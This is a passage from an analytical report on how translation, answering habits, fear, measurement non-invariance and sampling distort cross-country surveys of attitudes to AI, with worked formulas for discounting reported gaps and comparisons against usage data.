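Answers to questions about government should be adjusted using the higher falsification rates. If 80% of people in a country with China's level of control say they trust their government to regulate AI, the rate for the central government would reduce that figure to 51%, while the rate for local government would reduce it only to 76%. An ordinary poll can't show which rate applies, so it can't show whether people overwhelmingly trust the government or are evenly split. The same applies to support for state surveillance.

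The reported figure is still useful for some forecasts. If citizens will not criticise an AI system even in an anonymous survey, their government is unlikely to meet much open resistance when it introduces the system next year. It is harder to predict how long the silence will last, because in Kuran's example one person's small change of mind was enough to end it.

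## Testing whether a scale means the same in every country

Measuring the effect of translation, answering habits or fear usually takes a separate experiment for each. Researchers can also look for distortion without knowing its cause if they have asked several questions about the same attitude. If Poles like AI more than Britons do, they should give more favourable answers to every question. If their answers are more favourable than Britons' on one question but less favourable on another, something other than their overall attitude is affecting the answers.

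Tests of measurement invariance check whether people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers whichever country they live in.

### From attitude to answer

The tests rest on a model of how an attitude turns into an answer:

**answer = intercept + loading × latent attitude + error**

The intercept is the typical answer of someone whose attitude is at the zero point, and it is higher for statements that are easy to agree with. The loading is how many points the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The error covers everything else, such as a misread word, and averages zero over many people.

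Several questions about one attitude form a scale, and a person's score is usually the average of their answers. If the loadings are the same in two countries, then

**gap in scores = average gap in intercepts + average loading × gap in attitudes**

The gap in intercepts is a differential bias. The table shows how this bias affects average answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, to three questions that each have a loading of 1.

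| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Country B: same attitude, question 3 easier to agree with | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Country B: same attitude, all three questions easier to agree with | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Country B: attitude 0.3 more favourable | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

If a mild translation in country B makes only question 3 easier to agree with, country B scores 0.3 points higher than country A even though people in both countries feel the same. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this false gap is 0.2 standard deviations, which would shift a share near 50% by about 8 percentage points. Unequal intercepts can also hide a true gap. If people in country A were 0.3 points more favourable, both countries would score 4.3.

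A researcher can detect when only question 3 is easier to agree with in one country, because a more favourable attitude would have raised the answers to all three questions. But if all three are easier to agree with, no analysis of the answers can distinguish this from a more favourable attitude, because both produce identical answers.

Unequal loadings can also make one country look more moderate than another when attitudes are spread in the same way in both. Suppose a question has an intercept of 4 in both countries, but a loading of 1.0 in country A and 0.6 in country B. Enthusiasts with an attitude of +1 answer 5.0 in A and 4.6 in B, while sceptics with an attitude of −1 answer 3.0 in A and 3.4 in B.

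### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers fit the model to all the countries at once, then refit it several times, each time requiring more of its parameters to be equal across countries.

Configural invariance requires the same questions to belong together in every country, though their loadings and intercepts may differ. A scale that lacks it measures different things in different countries. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides a likely example. The survey asked people in nine countries how far they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers move together, was 0.78 in Italy, where people who trusted one power tended to trust the others, but only 0.30 in China. Chinese respondents gave their own country 6.17 out of 7 and the United States 3.22, so an average of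 the three answers hardly describes "trust in major powers" there.

A scale can also measure a single attitude in one language but fail to do so in another. German researchers designed the ATTARI-12, the balanced AI attitude scale, to measure a single attitude. *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety* (2026) reports that a single-factor model did not adequately fit the answers of 332 Poles.

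Metric invariance adds equal loadings, which lets researchers compare relationships between variables, such as whether optimism about AI goes with support for its military use as strongly in Spain as in Finland. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, the usual condition for comparing averages and so for ranking countries. Some researchers also test for strict invariance, which adds equal amounts of error, but comparing average attitudes does not require it.

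At each step the model fits the data a little worse, and researchers have to decide how much worse is too much. Most use the comparative fit index (CFI):

CFI = 1 − (χ² of the model − its degrees of freedom) / (χ² of the baseline − its degrees of freedom)

Here χ² measures the mismatch between a model and the data, and the degrees of freedom are the mismatch that chance alone would produce on average. The baseline is a deliberately bad model that treats the answers as unrelated to one another. A CFI of 1 is a perfect fit. By a common rule of thumb, which Jungherr and colleagues take from a 2007 paper by Chen, the scale fails if the CFI falls by more than .010 from one step to the next.

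The rule does not translate into points on a ranking. χ² adds up the mismatch over all countries and questions, so one badly distorted country among twelve may barely change the index. Even if the whole group passes, two particular countries may not be comparable.

### Support for military AI in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues applied all of these steps to their main subject, support for military AI. Between late January and early March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 members of its online panels in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 9,000 respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three of the uses involve lethal force and three do not, and within each group the uses differ in how much the AI can do without a human.

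| Use of AI | China | United Kingdom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.50 | 5.08 | 0.42 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.47 | 4.94 | 0.53 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.52 | 4.71 | 0.81 |
| Identifying targets for air strikes | 5.41 | 4.67 | 0.74 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 5.40 | 4.45 | 0.95 |
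| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.98 | 3.89 | 1.09 |

The use without human intervention was the least popular in every country, but its average score fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom.

When Jungherr and colleagues treated all six answers as measures of one attitude, metric invariance held, with the CFI falling from .982 to .980. Scalar invariance failed, because requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by a further .015, to .965. In the table, the Chinese lead over the British is more than twice as large for autonomous weapons as for satellite images, which may explain the failure. Autonomous weapons are also the use most weakly linked to the overall attitude, so a difference in that attitude alone would not produce the widest gap there.

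The researchers then treated attitudes to lethal and non-lethal uses as two separate factors. The CFI went from .987 to .986 at the metric step and to .977 at the scalar step, a fall of .009 that just passes. They therefore compare countries on lethal and non-lethal uses separately and call the national averages approximate. The two attitudes have a correlation of .96 within the sample, so whether the scale passes depends on a distinction that hardly shows up between individuals.

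Because metric invariance held, the six ratings can serve as one index for studying who supports military AI. Only about 5% of the variation in that index is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country. The strongest predictor is seeing AI as beneficial. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits goes with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness on foreign policy.

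Jungherr and colleagues predicted before the survey that people who see more risk in AI would support its military use less. Instead, these people support it slightly more, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful and do not want their army to be without it, or that some people find AI important and rate both its danger and its promise highly. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say, could also produce the link. Metric invariance doesn't rule this out, because the habit could inflate the relationship by the same amount in every country. The researchers also reported an invariance test only for the ratings of military uses, not for the risk scale.

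An invariance test also covers only people who answer. In France, 28.5% of respondents chose "cannot assess" for every military use, compared with 7.2% in Taiwan and 6.6% in China. People who answered none of the questions were more often older, female and less educated, and they saw fewer benefits in AI, so the French average of 4.97 is probably too high. If everyone who could not assess the uses had chosen the neutral 4, the French average would be 4.69 and the Chinese average would drop from 5.39 to 5.30, increasing China's lead from 0.42 to 0.61 points. When Jungherr and colleagues studied who supports military AI, they filled in the missing answers statistically, and the results barely changed when they left out people who had answered none of the questions.

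### Scales of general attitudes to AI

Few scales of general attitudes to AI have been tested this way across countries. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested the AIAS-4, a set of four statements that people rate from 1 to 10, on 511 people in Poland, 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States.

| Statement | Poland | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
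| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI technology in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI technology is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |
| Average | 5.46 | 5.48 | 6.16 |

Configural invariance held, but metric invariance held only after Talik and colleagues allowed the loading of the statement about humanity to differ between countries. Scalar invariance clearly failed, with a CFI of .975, a drop of .025. The CFI is 1 − 77.5/3,100, where 77.5 is the model's excess χ² and about 3,100 is the baseline's, judging by the published figures.

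Poland and the United Kingdom are level on average, but Poland scores higher on two statements and lower on the other two. Poland scores 0.29 points higher on "improve my life" and the United Kingdom 0.36 points higher on "use in the future", but neither difference is clearly larger than its sampling error. Comparing the gap between the two statements in each country gives a much clearer result, because the same people answered both. Britons rate their future use 1.13 points above the improvement to their lives, while Poles rate it only 0.48 points above. By a rough calculation, the difference between those gaps is more than four standard errors.

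Talik and colleagues advise against comparing average attitudes between the three countries. That seems too strict for comparisons with the United States, which leads both other countries on all four statements, by 0.44 to 1.31 points. A single odd question cannot explain such a consistent lead. The size of the American lead is uncertain, but its direction in these samples is not in much doubt.

Talik and colleagues think that the statement about humanity behaved differently because it measures a different attitude from the three statements about people's own lives. The Polish version also gives two translations of it side by side, "positive for humanity" and "brings humanity benefits", so translation may be part of the reason. This is a problem for the World Values Survey, whose only question on whether people like AI is whether it is good or bad for humanity.

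The ATAI scale also passed the test for equal loadings across countries but failed the test for scalar invariance. Its five statements, rated from 0 to 10, measure acceptance of AI ("I trust artificial intelligence") and fear of it ("Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind"). Its developers gave it to 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the United Kingdom, most of them students. The statement that AI will cause many job losses was only weakly related to fear among the Chinese respondents, with a standardised loading of 0.23 compared with 0.42 in Germany.

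Chinese respondents scored 6.88 on acceptance and Germans 4.81, a gap of about one standard deviation. The developers advise caution about this gap because of the failed test. The samples are another reason for caution, since many of the Chinese respondents attended a technical university. The pass on equal loadings is weak evidence because, with only 84 British respondents, the test had little chance of detecting a difference between British loadings and the others.

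One scale narrowly passed the test for equal intercepts across countries. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, Oksanen, Osma and colleagues used five statements rated from 1 to 7 to measure how confident people are that they can learn to use AI. They collected 20,173 responses in 12 countries on six continents and used 13,796 of them to compare countries. The comparative fit index (CFI) fell from .989 to .988 when loadings were held equal, and by a further .009, to .979, when intercepts were also held equal. The scale failed the test for strict invariance, where the CFI fell by another .021.

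Oksanen and colleagues also ran the test on five samples from Finland, all surveyed in one language. Requiring equal intercepts still lowered the CFI by .006, so the drop of .009 across 12 countries is not much larger than the drop within Finland.

### Failure between countries, stability over time

Scales for other political attitudes also tend to fail these tests. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which combines surveys from 155 countries, reports that researchers have repeatedly rejected full scalar invariance for the attitudes behind two of the paper's five political dimensions. Those researchers found that the World Values Survey's measures of support for democracy are only partly comparable across countries, and that its measures of value orientations are comparable only among a small group of rich democracies.

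In the same study, estimates for the same national population differed by up to 1.04 standard deviations between survey programmes, about the gap between Indonesia and Sweden on Ipsos's excitement question. A difference that large is not typical, and the programmes asked different questions. When one programme repeated its own questions in consecutive waves, the results differed by only 0.02 to 0.13 standard deviations on average.

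Oksanen and colleagues surveyed Finnish workers in the late summer of 2024 and again in early 2025. Their scale passed every step of the invariance test, including strict invariance, and the CFI stayed at .994 throughout. This also supports the view that a country's trend is more trustworthy than its place in a ranking, although a half-year test in Finland is weak evidence that a scale would keep its meaning over a decade in India.

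### Why the test cannot check a headline poll

Most of the figures that governments quote each come from a single question, so the test does not apply to them. The average answer to one question is its intercept plus its loading times the average attitude. A country with a high average may have a high intercept, a favourable public, or both, and the average alone is not enough to tell which. Ipsos's excitement statement, Pew's question on excitement and concern, and the World Values Survey's question on humanity all have this problem.

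Researchers who work with a single question can still check whether their results depend on particular countries or predictors. Flanders and Nungsari did this for the 192 other World Values Survey measures they used to explain favourable views of AI. When they kept only the 170 measures that enough people had answered in every country, the new estimates correlated at .994 with the old ones. Using only the 16 samples that began fieldwork in 2024 lowered the correlation to .935, and about 13% of the estimates changed sign. They state that these checks do not establish that the question works the same way in every language.

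Pollsters could make the test possible at modest cost by adding three or four related questions. They might find differences like those in the AIAS-4 results, where Poland ranked ahead of the United Kingdom on whether AI would improve people's lives but behind it on future use. A pollster who had asked only one of these questions would have seen only one of the two rankings.

### Partial invariance and alignment

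When a scale fails the scalar test, researchers can try to repair the comparison using partial invariance. They let the intercepts of the questions that cause the failure differ between countries and compare averages using the remaining questions. In the invented example, they would set question 3 aside and compare countries A and B on questions 1 and 2, which correctly shows no gap.

This works only if the questions that give consistent results are the sound ones. If a translator had made questions 1 and 2 harder to agree with by the same amount, but had translated question 3 accurately, the researcher would wrongly trust questions 1 and 2.

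With dozens of countries, choosing which intercepts to release becomes unmanageable, so researchers often use alignment. The software starts from the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. It then sets each country's average attitude so that most intercepts are nearly equal and any differences are concentrated in a few questions. One common version minimises the sum of the square roots of the absolute differences. In the example, if country B has the same average attitude as country A, its intercepts differ by 0, 0 and 0.9, and the sum is 0.95. If its average attitude is 0.3 more favourable, they differ by −0.3, −0.3 and 0.6, and the sum is 1.87. The software therefore estimates that the two countries have the same average attitude. Like partial invariance, alignment depends on most questions working the same way in most countries.

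*Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed the data behind a well-known global ranking. In the original study, 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions rated scientists on 12 questions covering four qualities, including benevolence and openness. Metric invariance held, but scalar invariance did not. A partial-invariance model produced no solution, and alignment produced a usable one only for benevolence and openness. Yang and Ma then compared three ways of scoring the countries.

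| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Countries that changed rank | Typical change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four qualities, and two qualities aligned | .971 | 62 of 68 | 3 places | 15 places |
| All four qualities, and two qualities not aligned | .971 | 62 of 68 | 3 places | 15 places |
| Two qualities not aligned, and the same two aligned | .995 | 36 of 68 | 1 place | 11 places |

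Almost all of the movement among the 62 countries that changed rank came from dropping half of the questions, so the figure is weak evidence that the scale lacks invariance. Alignment itself moved the typical country by one place. Dropping questions also explains why a negative link between trust in scientists and populist attitudes to science disappeared. The estimated links differed between the original score and each of the two-quality scores, but not between the aligned and unaligned versions.

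The choice of questions may therefore matter more to readers of an AI ranking than the statistical correction. A difference of three places in a list of 68 means little under any method, but the broad order stayed the same under all of them.

### Is invariance necessary?

Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) argue in *The mismeasure of culture* that the test gets in the way of comparing societies. They trace it to a concern for fairness in selecting individuals. If a university admits students by an exam score, two equally able applicants should get the same score whatever their background, and any effect of culture is a defect. But researchers who compare societies, they argue, are often looking for cultural differences, and a method that treats those differences as error can remove them along with the bias.

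One example is a scale of how fair people think their social system is, which had failed the scalar test in 30 countries. The failures were concentrated in countries where people largely agreed, such as Serbia and Lebanon, where most respondents thought the system unfair. When answers pile up near one end of a scale, they vary little, so the model has little information for estimating loadings. Countries with mixed opinions, such as the United States and Italy, passed.

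Kusano and colleagues then applied alignment, which classified 52% of the loadings and intercepts as unequal, about twice the usual limit of 25%. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.70 to 0.14, and Turkey, Serbia and Greece moved slightly above India. The unadjusted averages correlated at .60 with the World Bank's ratings of how well countries are governed, and the adjusted averages correlated less strongly. The researchers conclude that the unadjusted averages captured real differences and that alignment removed them.

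Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance? An overstated problem with misconceived causes* that when countries' averages are far apart on a scale with fixed ends, the scale fails invariance tests for arithmetic reasons, so failing does not show that people understood the questions differently. They also find that non-invariance does little to distort a scale's relationships with other variables.

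The military AI data fit part of this account. Answers tend to vary less in countries with higher average support, with the standard deviation falling from 1.46 in the United Kingdom to 0.90 in China. But China's average of 5.39 is well below the scale's maximum of 7, so the narrow spread there may come less from answers bunching at the top than from a habit of avoiding extreme answers, which would be a real difference in how people use the scale.

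In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), Meuleman and colleagues, who defend invariance testing, object that Welzel and colleagues treat the questions in a scale as defining the attitude, while most researchers treat the answers as effects of an attitude that exists independently. If the questions define the attitude, the answers need not move together, and the invariance test loses its purpose. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel and colleagues neither justify this view well enough nor discuss how it makes scales harder to validate. Distorted answers also still enter the total score under this view, so a bad translation does as much damage as before, and researchers have one fewer way of finding it.

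In the other reply, *The mismeasure of comparability*, Sterner and Goretzko agree with Kusano and colleagues that a scale should not have to pass an invariance test before countries are compared, but question their use of correlations with external indices as evidence of validity. A bias can also correlate with an index, as acquiescence may with national income, and the correlation will then wrongly appear to support the scale's validity.

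*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of average scores. For AI policy, the need for invariance depends on what the reader wants to know. A defence ministry that wants to know whether the public accepts autonomous weapons should look directly at the answers to that question. If Britons object to these weapons more than their general view of military AI would predict, the scale fails the scalar test, but the objection may be sincere. Invariance matters more to a forecaster who ranks countries by general optimism about AI, because one unusual question can move a country up or down the list. In both cases a failed test is a reason to look at the answers to each question, as with the AIAS-4, but it does not prove that the averages are wrong.

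### What a pass cannot show

Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test can detect only distortions that affect some questions more than others. If a bias raises the answer to each question in proportion to that question's loading, the model attributes all of it to the attitude, as in the invented example where all three questions were easier to agree with. The test also cannot show whether the sample resembles the population.

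The scale that passed in 12 countries is exposed to this problem. All five statements begin "I'm confident in my ability to", so a habit of agreeing, or a norm of modesty, would shift the answers to all five together. Out of a possible 35 points, Brazilians scored 28.7 on average and Japanese people 19.3, a gap of nearly two points per question on a seven-point scale. Earlier research found that people in Japan were the least likely to agree with survey statements of any kind, and the Brazilian sample leaned towards educated people with good internet access. The fall of .009 in the CFI is not evidence that the 9.4-point gap reflects a real difference in confidence.

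Statements that point in opposite directions can expose a habit of agreeing. In their survey on military AI, Jungherr and colleagues measured perceived benefits and perceived risks separately, with four statements each. Chinese respondents averaged 5.24 on benefits, 0.69 points above the American average of 4.55, and 4.56 on risks, 0.74 points below the American average of 5.30. Splitting these gaps in the same way as Ipsos's figures for excitement and nervousness attributes almost nothing to the habit of agreeing and about 0.7 points to attitudes. In Ipsos's own figures, the habit accounted for 13 of the 50 points. Stricter cleaning of the military AI survey may partly explain the difference, since Ipsos removed 1,388 people who rushed through it or gave the same answer repeatedly.

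The subtraction does not remove the effect of fear, because someone who thinks officials may read the answers will rate the benefits high and the risks low.

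## How much to discount a reported gap between countries

Suppose a survey reports that 83% of people in China and 33% in the United States find AI products exciting. The errors described so far have rough sizes, so an analyst can use them to estimate the real gap, with a margin of error, rather than accept the reported 50 points. The analyst first subtracts any bias whose direction and approximate size the evidence shows, then treats the remaining bias as extra uncertainty.

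### Subtracting errors with a known direction

Two errors are known to widen the reported 50-point gap between China and the United States. Ipsos's paired statements on excitement and nervousness suggest that a habit of agreeing accounts for 13 points. Fear of the state probably adds another 3 to 10, but both errors affect some of the same people, so 5 is a reasonable further deduction. Subtracting both leaves a gap of 32 points.

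How much to subtract from India's 32-point lead over Japan depends on how much of it the analyst attributes to habits in answering surveys rather than to sincere mixed feelings. An analyst who attributes half to each would subtract 16 points.

Most errors, such as those from translation, could make a reported gap look larger or smaller than it is, so subtracting a guess would be as likely to add an error as to remove one.

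### The formula for the remaining bias

The best estimate of the true gap is

**best estimate = observed gap × τ² / (τ² + σ_b² + σ_s²)**

All three symbols are standard deviations in percentage points. τ (tau) is the typical size of the true gaps between countries, σ_b is the typical size of the differential bias that remains, and σ_s is the typical sampling error of a gap. The fraction is the share of the variance in reported gaps that comes from real differences in opinion, and also the share of a reported gap to keep.

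The estimate is smaller than the reported gap because a very large gap is more likely to have had bias working in its favour than against it. In the same way, the student with the top mark in an exam was probably a little lucky as well as good. The estimate still has an error, whose typical size is

√[ share kept × (σ_b² + σ_s²) ]

With illustrative values of 20 points for τ, 12 for σ_b and 2 for σ_s, the share of a reported gap to keep is 400 / (400 + 144 + 4), or 0.73. A reported gap of 50 points shrinks to about 36, with a standard deviation of about 10 and a 95% range of 16 to 57, so the country ahead in the poll is almost certainly truly ahead. A reported gap of 10 points shrinks to about 7 with the same standard deviation, so the range is −13 to 28. The chance that the country ahead in the poll is truly ahead is then about three in four, compared with one in two without the poll.

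Interviewing everyone in both countries would raise the share to keep only from 0.730 to 0.735.

For China and the United States, σ_b should be lower than 12, because the analyst has already subtracted two of the errors and only one country's respondents answered in translation. With σ_b at 10, the estimated gap falls from the remaining 32 points to about 25, give or take 9. A fair answer to the minister is that China is well ahead, probably by about half the reported gap.

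The formula assumes that, before seeing the poll, the analyst has no reason to expect either country to be ahead. Often there is a reason, and a better starting point is the gap one would expect from similar countries:

best estimate = expected gap + share kept × (observed gap − expected gap)

Neighbouring countries' answers predict a country's own average surprisingly well. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used data on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. The average answer in the rest of a country's region typically differed from the country's own average by only 5.6% of the length of the scale. Neighbours may share biases as well as opinions, though, especially if they share a language or a tendency to agree with survey statements.

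### How much bias to assume

The size of the discount depends mainly on σ_b. An analyst who raises σ_b must also lower τ, because the published figures show how widely the reported gaps are spread, and if more of that spread is bias, less of it is real. In the example, the gaps have a standard deviation of √548, or about 23 points. The table keeps this spread fixed and changes σ_b.

| Differential bias, σ_b | True gaps, τ | Share kept | 50-point gap becomes | 10-point gap becomes | Chance that the country 10 points ahead is truly ahead |
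|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 23 | 95% | 47 ± 5 | 9 ± 5 | 96% |
| 12 points | 20 | 73% | 36 ± 10 | 7 ± 10 | 76% |
| 14 points | 19 | 64% | 32 ± 11 | 6 ± 11 | 71% |
| 20 points | 12 | 26% | 13 ± 10 | 3 ± 10 | 60% |

A value of 5 might suit two countries that share a language and a pollster. For countries that both answered in translation, the allowances suggested earlier were about 11 points for translation, 7 for answering habits and 5 for social desirability. Together these come to √(11² + 7² + 5²), or about 14 points, before any allowance for who is in the sample.

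Another way to estimate σ_b is to compare surveys of the same countries. If two surveys measure the same attitude, and their biases are unrelated and similar in size, the correlation between their country figures equals the share of a reported gap to keep. Pew's and Ipsos's rankings have a correlation of only about 0.3, which would mean keeping about 30% and put σ_b at nearly 20 points. That is probably too pessimistic, because the two pollsters asked different questions and the calculation counts every real difference between the questions as bias. Biases that both surveys share make the estimate more optimistic, because they raise the correlation.

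With a third survey, C, an analyst no longer has to assume that the biases are similar in size. The share to keep for survey A is

r_AB × r_AC / r_BC

where r_AB is the correlation between surveys A and B, and so on. If the correlations were 0.3 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C and 0.6 between B and C, the shares would be 20% for A, 45% for B and 80% for C. Survey A would be the odd one out.

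These calculations work only if the surveys ask the same thing, and AI surveys seldom do. In September 2026, Gallup and Pew each published results from 37 countries within a week of each other. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) described a mostly positive mood in Gallup's results. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) described pessimism about jobs and inequality in Pew's. Both results may be right, since a person can enjoy a chatbot and expect it to put other people out of work. The pollsters could measure the bias by each asking one of the other's questions, with the same wording and translations, in a single wave.

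### Levels: five surveys of Americans

If σ_b for a gap is 12 points, each country's own figure has a bias of about 12/√2, or 8.5 points, on top of any bias that all countries share. The choice of question can matter more than either of these biases. Roser compared five surveys that American pollsters ran in 2026, all with randomly recruited samples.

| Survey | People | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
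| Pew | 3,488 | 9% more excited than concerned | 52% more concerned than excited |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 3,270 | 9% | nearly 40% say more harm than good |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,320 | 17% expect a positive impact on the country | 42% expect a negative one |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 | 34% more good than harm | 55% more harm than good |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | 2,545 | 2% "extremely good" for society | 17% "extremely bad" |

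All five agree on the direction, but the levels differ widely within one country, one language and one year. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 40% of Americans expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% positively. In the same sample, 31% expected a negative effect on themselves and 23% a positive one, so the lead of negative over positive answers fell from 24 points to 8.

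A government should be wary of claims that begin "only 9% of Americans". If another reasonable wording of the survey question would change a conclusion, the reported percentage cannot support that conclusion.

### Rankings

With the illustrative values, a country needs a reported lead of about 23 points before the chance that it is truly ahead reaches 95%. If σ_b is 14, it needs a lead of 29 points. Most neighbours in a published ranking are one or two points apart, so the chance that the higher one is truly ahead is only slightly above 50%. A reader can sort countries into high, middle and low groups and ignore the order within each.

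Even the group a country falls into depends on the question. When YouGov asked people in 17 markets about AI's expanding role in daily life, 34% of Indonesians called themselves cautious, the highest share of any market. In Ipsos's survey, Indonesians are among the most excited. A briefing could truthfully present Indonesia as either enthusiastic or worried compared with the rest of its region, depending on which survey it cited.

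### Trends within one country

How much of a country's bias cancels out of a trend depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between the bias in the first year and the bias in the second:

typical bias in a change = 8.5 × √[2(1 − ρ)]

If the pollster keeps the same methods in both years, the correlation between the two years' biases (ρ) might be 0.95, and the typical bias in the change would be under 3 points. If the pollster moves from telephone to web or buys respondents from a new panel, ρ might fall to 0.5, and the typical bias in the change would be 8.5 points, as large as the bias in a single year's level.

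True changes over time are also smaller than true gaps between countries, which makes them harder to detect. If opinion in a typical country moves by about 5 points a year, the 14-point rise in nervousness that Ipsos recorded in India probably reflects a true rise of about 10 points, give or take 3, if the method did not change. With a new panel, the estimate would fall to 3 points, give or take 4, so there may have been no rise at all. Trends are therefore more reliable than rankings only when the method stays the same.

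A trend can pass this test and still mislead anyone who extends it. In the survey by Gallup and Bentley University, American attitudes to AI improved for two years, then worsened in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40%, according to Semafor. Gallup used its own randomly recruited panel, so the reversal is probably real.

Gallup's global median will probably shift when India, Australia and Malaysia are added, a break in the series that is easy to miss. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) notes that the first 37 countries did not include them. Online panels have a newer problem: AI agents can pass as human respondents and get through standard quality checks, according to a 2025 paper by Westwood that Wang cites. If such agents enter some countries' panels faster than others, both the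 trends and the rankings will drift.

### Relationships

Comparisons between people within a country need no discount for a bias that affects everyone there equally, so metric invariance is enough for them. Relationships between country averages do need a discount, even when the bias is unrelated to national income. Random bias multiplies a correlation by the square root of the share of a reported gap that is kept after discounting. If that share is 73%, a true correlation of 0.80 between excitement about AI and an accurately measured trait would appear as 0.68.

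A pattern among individuals can also reverse when countries are compared. Gault reports that in Gallup's survey frequent users of AI generally worry less and trust it more, while rich countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about the future. Policymakers therefore can't assume from the first finding that worry will fade as AI spreads. Begeek reports that 68% of daily users in the United States say they are worried, and Gallup's own researchers do not know whether use builds trust or trust leads to use.

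### Opinion set against behaviour

A poll can be checked against what people do. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The estimates come from usage data collected by Microsoft's software, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. They have errors too, probably largest where few people use Microsoft's products, but respondents' habit of agreeing, a translator's choice of word or fear of an interviewer cannot affect them.

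Countries where people worry more about AI do not tend to use it less. A Gallup scientist told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry. Five of them are also in Microsoft's top 15 for use, with Ireland fourth at 48.4%. Malta is not among the 25 countries that Microsoft lists.

Excitement does not go with high use either. Between 76% and 83% of respondents in China, India and Indonesia told Ipsos that AI products excite them, but none of the three is in Microsoft's top 25 countries by AI use, where Italy ranks last at 30.2%. Singapore and Thailand make a cleaner comparison. More than 80% of respondents in both expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years (Stanford HAI, 2026). *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (RYT9, 2026), a Thai news report, says that 64.3%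 of working-age Singaporeans used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 13.4% of Thais.

Access explains much of the difference. In Microsoft's figures, 27.5% of people in the richer "Global North" use generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the "Global South". About 70% and 48% respectively have basic digital skills. Dividing the share who use AI by the share with those skills gives roughly 39% and 32%, so most of the relative gap disappears among people with the skills to use AI. Growth in use has also not followed enthusiasm. The share of users grew by 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, although Ipsos finds Japanese respondents much less excited about AI than those in most of Asia. Microsoft attributes the growth to better performance in local languages.

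Self-reported use raises a different problem, because two measures of "AI use" can differ by more than most countries differ from each other. YouGov found in August 2025 that between 54% and 71% of people in several Western countries had ever used AI for personal reasons and between 11% and 19% did so daily. Microsoft's estimates for the large Western countries at about that time, from 28% in Italy to 44% in France, fall between "ever" and "daily", as expected. Gallup's 2026 figures are harder to reconcile with Microsoft's. Gault reports that in the median country 43% of people use AI every day, but in the first quarter of 2026 only six countries in Microsoft's data had more than 43% using generative AI at all. Gallup's respondents may have counted more products as AI, the 43% may describe only people who know of AI, some respondents may have exaggerated, or Microsoft may be missing users.

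### Opinion and support for rules

General feelings about AI are also a weak guide to which rules people want. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. People who expected AI to have a very positive impact were less likely to say this, but 43% still did, according to ScienceBlog. That group must have included fewer than 225 of the 1,320 respondents, so the margin of error is at least 6 points either way.

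Public concern about AI does not always match a country's laws. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that the share of adults mainly concerned about AI was lowest in South Korea, at 16%, and about half in the United States. Yet South Korea has had a comprehensive AI law in force since January 2026, and the US Congress has passed nothing comparable. Two countries are weak evidence, but if public worry produced regulation, we would expect the opposite.

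### Why simulated respondents do not help

Some researchers hope to replace missing or biased surveys by asking language models to answer as if they were particular people, a method called silicon sampling. Wang tested it by giving two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, descriptions of 685 real European Social Survey respondents per country. Each model answered 42 questions as each respondent, and Wang compared its answers with the respondents' own.

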